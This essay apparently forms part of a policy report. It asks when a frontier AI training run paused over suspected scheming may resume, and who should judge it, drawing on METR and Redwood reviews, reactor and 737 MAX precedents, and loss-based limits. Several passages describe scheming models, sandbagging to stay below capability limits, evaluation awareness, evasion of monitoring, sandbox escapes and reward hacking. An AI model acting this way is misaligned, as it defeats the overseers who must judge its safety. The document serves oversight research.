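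Outside evaluators have less to gain from a restart. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though developers give it free use of their models. The greater danger to its independence is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, a concern experts raised in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. An evaluator known for refusing approval might not be invited back. There are also too few evaluators. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers, though it has raised money to pay them.

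State institutes don't need a developer's goodwill to survive, and the UK institute has published unwelcome findings about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work under voluntary agreements, so a developer that expected an unfavorable judgment could decline the test. A judge also needs time to check its first results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers found two security flaws in an OpenAI product in 2025 and at first believed that no attacker could use them. They later combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time.

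The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. This gives it more influence over release than over training. An American developer could resume a training run at home and deal with the European rules when it was ready to sell the model in Europe.

California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 providing for outside auditors of AI developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups the Illinois law with others in California and New York as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. An auditor makes these disclosures more trustworthy, but disclosure alone does not keep a training run paused.

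*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuseonx, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to undergo yearly audits of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce to judge whether the frameworks were good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including the risk from a company's internal use of its models.

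The second kind of audit is much more useful for a pause over scheming, because a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly. The newsletter's objection is that if only a few firms qualify as verifiers, a long queue could stop a company as surely as a ban. The bill's sponsors foresaw this and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the market for verifiers every year. The queue would be longer for restarts, because few verifiers could judge claims about a model's aims.

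No international body can yet judge whether scaling should resume. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but it summarises evidence for governments and does not inspect companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and forbid dangerous research until development could proceed safely. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries do not trust each other. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can establish whether a model is scheming, so a body set up to verify the agreement would probably be better at enforcing a pause than at deciding when to end it.

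These candidates are less separate than they appear in the table. METR's *Featured Research* lists partnerships with the UK institute and technical help to the EU AI Office, in addition to its work with the developers. If three bodies rely on the same METR analysis to approve a restart, their approvals amount to one judgement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most ambitious outside judgement so far was METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It tested whether an outsider could get the evidence, reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it, although the study was not about scheming.

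METR worked on the study for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

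The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Whoever judges whether scaling can resume would need to be just as sceptical of a team's confidence that its model is honest.

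METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and it found that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration.

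Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a serious reason in this case, because publishing them could have added to the danger METR was measuring. It would be a weaker reason to hide the results of a test for scheming, because those results would seldom help a rival train faster.

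The redactions limit how much a verdict can reassure outsiders. Suppose an outsider believes that an evaluator would approve 95 percent of honest models, but would also approve 5 percent of schemers through error or pressure. Approval is then 19 times as likely for an honest model as for a schemer, so it would lower an outsider's estimate of the probability of scheming from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. The evaluator may have seen evidence strong enough to lower it to 0.1 percent, but an outsider who sees only the verdict cannot justify an estimate that low.

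### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had less time and less freedom at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that could not leave the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the company's internal safeguards, including its monitoring.

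OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

For exit criteria, the timing of the review matters more than the particular flaws it found. The evaluators examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October, after the second of its pauses, and the summary appeared three weeks later. The review helped OpenAI find flaws to repair, but no outsider had confirmed the repairs when training resumed. An exit criterion that relies on outside review would need a second review after the repairs and before the restart.

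The terms of these and other recent reviews suggest that developers have been trading access against publicity.

| Review | What METR could see | What the developer could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account of misalignment risk, October 2026 | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| OpenAI's internal safeguards, with Redwood, October 2026 | Code, documents and some staff for three weeks | Everything beyond a broad summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
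| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews for 11 weeks | Any non-public information; METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted it |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Nearly what the company's own risk assessors see | Information in narrow categories; METR may dispute the redactions |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. It needed no redactions, but it relied only on Anthropic's own report. The acceleration study had far better evidence, but most of it was removed before publication.

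On 14 October METR published its own terms for assessing risk. It wants private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also asks for the right to disclose whether its findings depend on something the developer removed. A public judge should accept no less than these terms, because they let readers tell a well-supported verdict from one whose support is missing.

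### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced its embedded team the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

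This arrangement is better for investigating suspected scheming than a brief test of a finished model. Amodei's September plan, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, called for embedded evaluators to assess training processes as well as models, and to check whether a company followed the practices it claimed. They could see which environments had rewarded cheating and how many versions of a model had failed an audit before one passed. The exclusion of architecture may still hamper them, since interpreting a model's internals usually requires some knowledge of how it is built.

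Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticized the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks have whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can give orders, whereas METR's team can report that Anthropic has restarted too early but cannot prevent the restart.

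Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that evaluators should be issuing verdicts yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control, and that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to work like scientists, publishing as much evidence as they can so that readers need to trust only their honesty, not their judgement. Competitors could then copy good safety methods, scientists outside the industry could contribute, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent.

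Cotra's argument applies most strongly to weak methods, and tests for scheming are among the weakest. But unless the pause is to last until scientists agree, somebody would have to judge the evidence before then. Full publication also carries a risk, because developers train models on public text and a future model could learn from a detailed report how evaluators try to catch schemers. Evaluators could publish results immediately but withhold the test material until they stop using it, and a second evaluator could check it privately in the meantime.

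### Restarting a reactor

Nuclear regulators have long experience of deciding when a shut-down reactor may restart. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water at that spot.

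The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was partly to blame. Its resident inspectors at the plant, the closest nuclear equivalent of embedded evaluators, had not found the corrosion. In autumn 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year for inspection because similar reactors had developed cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner expense. The operating company had also given the NRC false information about earlier inspections, for which it paid $28 million in 2006.

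The restart process was stricter. The NRC formed a special oversight panel, which held regular public meetings and issued a restart checklist in August 2002. The first heading covered whether the company had correctly identified the root causes, and others covered safety equipment, maintenance programmes, the conduct of managers and staff, and readiness to operate. Inspectors closed an item only after checking the company's work themselves.

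Replacing the lid was one of the easier parts, because the company could buy one from an unfinished plant in Michigan. The wider review found other faults, including emergency cooling pumps that debris could have damaged. In December 2003, with the equipment largely ready, inspectors found that the operators' performance was still not good enough, and the plant stayed shut for further work. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, after two years, and ordered annual independent assessments of the plant's management and safety culture for the next five years.

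The Davis-Besse case is a useful precedent for AI developers because the NRC judged the organisation as well as the reactor. Anthropic's reviewers had dismissed warnings about flawed training environments, and OpenAI's August repairs failed within weeks. A checklist on the Davis-Besse model would cover whether the company had corrected the habits behind such mistakes, and someone outside the company would close each item.

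### Returning an aircraft to service

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what other judges of the evidence can do when the first one has failed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so two days later, after most of the world had already grounded it.

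The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. A review by experts from the FAA, nine other aviation authorities and NASA found that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, but news of the change had not reached everyone who needed it.

Foreign regulators then declined to rely on the FAA's approval alone. Within a month of the grounding, the European regulator, EASA, had given the FAA four conditions for the aircraft's return:

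1. EASA would itself approve Boeing's design changes.
2. EASA would complete its own, broader review of the design.
3. Investigators would have to understand the two accidents sufficiently.
4. Crews would have to be adequately trained.

These conditions specify a judge, a body of evidence and a claim, so they come close to an exit criterion written before anyone knew the result. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and EASA did in January 2021. China approved it in December 2021. Canada and EASA, unlike the FAA, let pilots silence a distracting stall warning in some circumstances. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and issued those certificates itself.

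Both restarts depended on engineers first understanding the faults, which would probably not be possible in a pause over scheming. Engineers could measure the corrosion and replace the lid. They could also reproduce the MCAS failure in a simulator, change the software so that it compared two sensors, and confirm that the failure no longer occurred. The first heading of the NRC's checklist and EASA's third condition both required this kind of understanding. If applied literally to scheming, these requirements might never be met, since even Anthropic's explanation of visible misconduct did not hold up in its own later experiments.

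A judge who waives the requirement is no longer doing what the NRC and EASA did. The restart would then be justified by containment, or by a statistical argument that scheming was unlikely, and the judge should tell the public so. The comparison also fails because a training run changes the model that the judge approved, whereas a repaired reactor is the same reactor after it starts up.

### Amodei's five proposals

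In June 2026, Amodei proposed a system patterned on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model's deployment. That power would not stop a developer from restarting training.

His proposals of 30 November go further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) set out five rules for US legislation:

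1. Developers must assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test the most advanced models, and the government may block unsafe ones.
3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's.
4. A more capable new model must wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it may help to improve later ones.
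5. Safety must keep pace with capability. If a model passes certain capability limits without matching improvements in safeguards, the government may block its training or deployment.

The fifth rule is the most relevant because it would give someone other than the developer the power to keep a run paused. It also implies an exit criterion, since the run could resume once the safeguards had caught up. As outlined, the rule doesn't define the limits or the evidence that would show the safeguards were sufficient. A scheming model could also stay below a capability limit by underperforming.

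Amodei announced the proposals together with Anthropic's pretraining delay. The company's 14-day wait is far shorter than the one he wants the law to require.

thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that they have teeth. He cannot see how a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. As a warning, he cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate scaling policy. Independent auditing helps with this only if the auditor may reject the report and something follows from the rejection.

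Some members of Congress want more. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. After the September plan, Representative Ro Khanna had called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, and Ted Lieu had asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn its models off (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026)). Lieu's question is useful because an inspector could test whether Anthropic can do this.

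Giving an agency this power also creates the opposite danger, that a government could use it to punish a company it disliked or approve one it favoured without proper scrutiny. Amodei acknowledged this in June and asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons would help, as would leaving the finding to technical staff whom ministers cannot easily dismiss. In late 2026 the pressure was mostly to restart, as President Trump opposed binding rules and warned that strict regulation would slow the United States down.

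### The votes in Congress

Trump's opposition is the main obstacle to all five rules. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November elections. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, it would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to succeed.

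Wiblin expects that a bill weak enough to attract that many votes might not be very useful. He suggests attaching measures to must-pass legislation, starting with those both parties already like, such as whistleblower protection. Whistleblower protection would indirectly help a judge of restarts, because an employee who knew a developer had hidden a failed test could report it safely. Public opinion is more favourable than the vote counts. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

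Supporters also disagree about who should judge the evidence. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models and considers private audits insufficient on their own. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put testing in the Department of Energy. Their bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill lists "scheming behavior" among the incidents that tests should look for. But it makes deployment conditional on the tests, so like Amodei's June proposal it would come too late to stop a training run.

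Federal law might also remove existing judges of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws, whereas Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### When the judges disagree

If several bodies judge whether scaling can resume, they will sometimes disagree. Suppose three bodies each approve a scheming model 20 percent of the time and refuse an honest one 20 percent of the time. How often their joint decision is wrong depends on the voting rule and on whether they make the same mistakes.

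| Rule | Chance that a scheming model restarts | Chance that an honest model stays paused |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Any of three can veto, independent errors | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Either rule, if all three always err together | 20% | 20% |

Requiring a majority of judges to approve a restart reduces both false restarts and false holds, while giving each judge a veto nearly eliminates false restarts but causes many false holds. Neither rule helps if the judges all rely on the same tests or the same METR report. Having each judge gather different evidence, such as training records for one and the model's internals for another, would therefore be better than adding more judges.

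Outside evaluators have no vote today, so they usually express dissent by publishing it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had overlooked that research might speed up substantially before it was fully automated. Six months later METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed with human researchers still in charge. METR had identified a real gap, but nothing obliged Anthropic to act on it. In a dispute over restarting, a correct dissent might get attention only after the training run had finished.

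Aviation regulators did not have to agree on the 737 MAX, because each could ban it from its own airspace. An American decision to resume domestic flights did not put passengers in China at risk. National bans offer less protection against AI training, because a catastrophe caused by a model trained in California could reach every country. A foreign government that thought training had resumed too early could ban the finished model, but the danger it feared might already exist by then.

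A workable compromise would let any judge veto a restart by naming a specific, unresolved defeater that others can check, such as an unexplained violation in a honeypot or a repair that nobody has verified. The judge would have to state what evidence would remove the objection, and an appeal panel could overrule a veto that didn't include this. Judges could not veto a restart over the starting probability of scheming, which a majority could settle, or over how much risk is tolerable, which an accountable public body could settle. Under this rule, METR and Redwood could have held up OpenAI's October restart until someone had checked the fixes, but a general distrust of the company would not have been enough.

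## Whether criteria can be fixed in advance

A judge who blocks a restart over an unresolved defeater needs a criterion to measure it against. If nobody wrote one before the pause, the developer and the judge will argue about the standard when both know which one favours them. But a criterion written in advance may rely on a method that no longer works by the time anyone applies it.

### Reasons to write them early

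The pressure to restart grows during a pause, as customers leave and rivals catch up. A company that waits until the pause to decide how much evidence is enough will be tempted to accept whatever it has.

Anthropic has published no criterion for ending its delay of pretraining, and it alone will decide when to end it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company will see when pretraining begins. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. With a published criterion, outsiders could also have judged when the delay should end.

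Fixing the criteria in advance would also benefit rival developers. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. If developers knew what would end a pause, they could build the necessary monitoring before they needed it and check whether others were keeping to the same terms.

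Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) sketches such a rule. A developer would pause if it made three years of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less and AI was plausibly the cause. It would also pause if a model passed a test of autonomous AI research, for example by completing five of ten tasks. It could then continue only with protections that include security able to resist a hostile state, outside approval of major decisions, and monitoring good enough to "guarantee" that misaligned AI was not poisoning the development process.

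Only the conditions for stopping have numerical thresholds. Developers can measure how fast they are progressing. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by autumn 2026, which is close to the first trigger, although METR used a later baseline and the faster pace had not yet lasted 18 months. But nobody knows how to measure whether monitoring is good enough to guarantee that a scheming model has done no damage.

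### Reasons to wait

An exit criterion written in 2024 would probably have relied heavily on monitoring models' written reasoning. Greg Brockman of OpenAI now expects that method to become less effective because advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Behavioural tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It also reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what most people would have expected. A criterion that automatically discounted good test results to allow for evaluation awareness would have made the wrong correction in this case.

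Opinion about where AI progress comes from has changed twice in two years. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining were losing their basis, because companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. OpenAI's later figures support him for that period. As thezvi points out, they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A rule from 2023 that covered only pretraining would have missed most of the progress in those years. Then, in early 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again, which a rule from 2025 that ignored pretraining would have missed.

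The 10²⁶-operation threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill may already be too high. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic used less compute than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that comes closer to an industry-wide exit criterion than earlier proposals from developers. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until researchers reach a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI models, for example by developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would then set another limit and milestone.

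He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text that it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor a loss of 0. OpenAI tests its models on part of its own codebase, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, that model began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

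Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect. He has also not defined the milestone beyond his example, or said who would judge whether it has been reached. Of the five parts of an exit criterion, the proposal supplies a rough claim and a clear default, which is that developers stay below the limit until they reach the milestone.

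In their statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman supported the idea with two principles. The first is to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. The second is to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that they want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They too did not specify numbers, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea".

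Evidence about scheming is relevant to the second principle but could not satisfy the first. Even if an audit somehow proved a model honest, society would still have to decide how far beyond human intelligence to go. A pause over scheming needs its own exit criterion, or it could become a pause over that larger question without anyone deciding that it should.

There may be little time to fill in the details of the criteria. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. If developers set a loss limit of 0.70, a developer at 0.76 would reach it in less than five months at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. The recent trend covers only part of a year, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape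 may be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

Developers would also have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If a developer split text into 1.3 times as many tokens as OpenAI does, a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would score 0.70 instead of 0.91. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Developers could report loss per byte of text, as Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested.

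Microsoft has tested one of its models on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. Other developers would need the same data or a shared substitute, but they could then train on the test text.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he would combine several measures: a score for the finished model's capabilities, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, a record of how much AI is speeding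 up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successors.

Pachocki had already listed the same drawback and proposed using loss alongside other measurements. He and Kaplan differ mainly in emphasis. Pachocki wants to watch pretraining because he thinks surprising new capabilities come from it, while Kaplan points to large gains that came without it.

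Both are partly right about scheming. Reinforcement learning may give a model a hidden aim or strengthen one, and a limit on loss would not prevent either. But Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so pretraining may make an existing aim harder to detect. An exit criterion for scheming would therefore have to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

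### Criteria that nobody can meet

Zach Stein-Perlman made a more basic objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He wrote that, even if resuming is safe, nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, demanding such evidence amounts to a ban.

The current evidence largely supports him. To reduce the probability of scheming from 10 to 0.1 percent, an audit would have to catch about 350 model organisms without a miss, and nobody could be sure that they resembled natural schemers. His claim is weaker when the developer has to show less, for instance that its containment would hold.

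Pachocki's milestone could also be met without proving that a model is safe. Researchers could plausibly build a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, perhaps from the methods that read a model's active concepts, and the new monitor might then reveal that the paused model is scheming. A usable milestone would therefore need to cover both the monitor's reliability and what it finds in the paused model. For example, the monitor might have to catch 95 of 100 model organisms that its designers had never seen, and then find nothing suspicious in the model under review.

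Kaplan suggests, more modestly, that developers can still track specific misconduct, such as sandbox escapes and tampering with evaluations, if they strengthen their separate monitoring models in proportion to the models being watched. That would help a developer argue that scheming could not cause a catastrophe during training, but it would provide little evidence about a schemer that was waiting to act.

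A vague condition can be as hard to meet as a strict one. Amodei has argued that the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better, so no lead would ever be large enough. A cautious judge could likewise keep asking for more monitoring before calling it "adequate". A numerical threshold might turn out to be wrong, but people could at least tell when a developer had reached it.

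If a criterion turns out to be one that can't be met, decision-makers can accept a long pause, settle for a weaker claim, or replace the criterion with a rule about how fast to scale.

A long hold is the consistent choice for anyone who thinks the original standard was right. The hold would have to cover more than large training runs. Stein-Perlman warns that if developers stop only those, they will keep discovering better algorithms, and a country that stole them could abruptly end the pause. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until developers agree on rules. Such an agreement is easier to get than evidence of safety, but it is a different exit criterion, because developers could agree on rules while one of their models was scheming.

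A developer that has failed to show that its model is not scheming will be tempted to switch to whatever weaker claim it can support. Relying on a weaker claim is safer if the criterion already includes it. The criterion could therefore list the permitted claims in advance, state what each would allow, and set a separate limit for each.

### Limiting the pace instead

The third response avoids the question of scheming altogether. Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps, which limit how much computing a company may devote to making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a cap might work:

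1. The company logs every task its chips perform, with the chip-hours used and details such as who ran it.
2. AI systems and people sort the tasks into work that improves capabilities and work that does not.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
4. An outside auditor checks the published figures.

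In one illustration, a cap reduces capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. An auditor can check this allocation without knowing anything about the model's aims.

The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) expect companies to relabel their work, so the two would rather count some harmless work than miss some that matters. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower one, partly so that companies can use the rest of their computing for safety.

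Stein-Perlman's second choice is a waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants before a new model may help to improve later ones. An older idea is to limit results instead of resources. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability. If developers agreed to lower their loss by no more than 0.05 a year, for example, the limit would cut OpenAI's pace since early 2026, about 0.156 a year, by about two thirds. But equal steps in loss may not stay equally safe. Pachocki expects that as loss approaches its unknown minimum, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence.

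All these rules provide more time but don't require anyone to use it well. Suppose that at full speed, developers are 12 months from a model that could cause a catastrophe if it schemed, and researchers are 20 months from a reliable audit. A cap that halves the pace delays the model to month 24, four months after the audit is ready. If the audit takes 30 months instead, the model arrives six months before the audit, and a rule that limits only pace would allow developers to build it.

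Competition with China complicates the choice between these rules. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. It concludes that limits on computing would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. Delaying public releases would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But a release delay also does the least about scheming, because it does not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, where a scheming model could influence its successors.

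Altman wrote in September that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. A pace rule is reasonable when nobody has specific grounds to suspect a model, but after a pause over scheming, it would let developers restart without answering the question that caused the pause. It may sometimes be the best option available, but a government that chooses it should still set a point at which developers must stop if they have found no better evidence.

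### How developers could game the criteria

A developer can meet a criterion without becoming any safer, sometimes unintentionally. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's figures for loss and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
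| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss does not account for. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, says loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

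A developer facing such a limit would have good commercial reasons to shift effort to reinforcement learning. That could make scheming more likely, because flawed reward environments can teach a model to chase its score or pursue other unintended goals. Anthropic's larger pretrained models have also done better on its automated misalignment tests, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). According to IT之家, Kaplan cautioned that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates these results.

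Developers could also manipulate the loss. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to raise a model's loss while barely reducing the abilities that matter. For instance, a developer whose limit was measured on code could leave some code out of pretraining and train on it later. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives.

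A capability score covers the whole of training, which closes the gap that o3 exposed. But *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the spacing of the scale depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain need not mean the same increase in ability everywhere on it. The score also depends on the finished model trying its best, so a schemer could lower it by underperforming. A schemer would probably find it harder to control its loss, which developers can measure before the model has learned to act as an agent. Since loss protects better against a deceptive model and a capability score protects better against a developer that shifts its effort to later training, a criterion could require a model to stay below limits on both.

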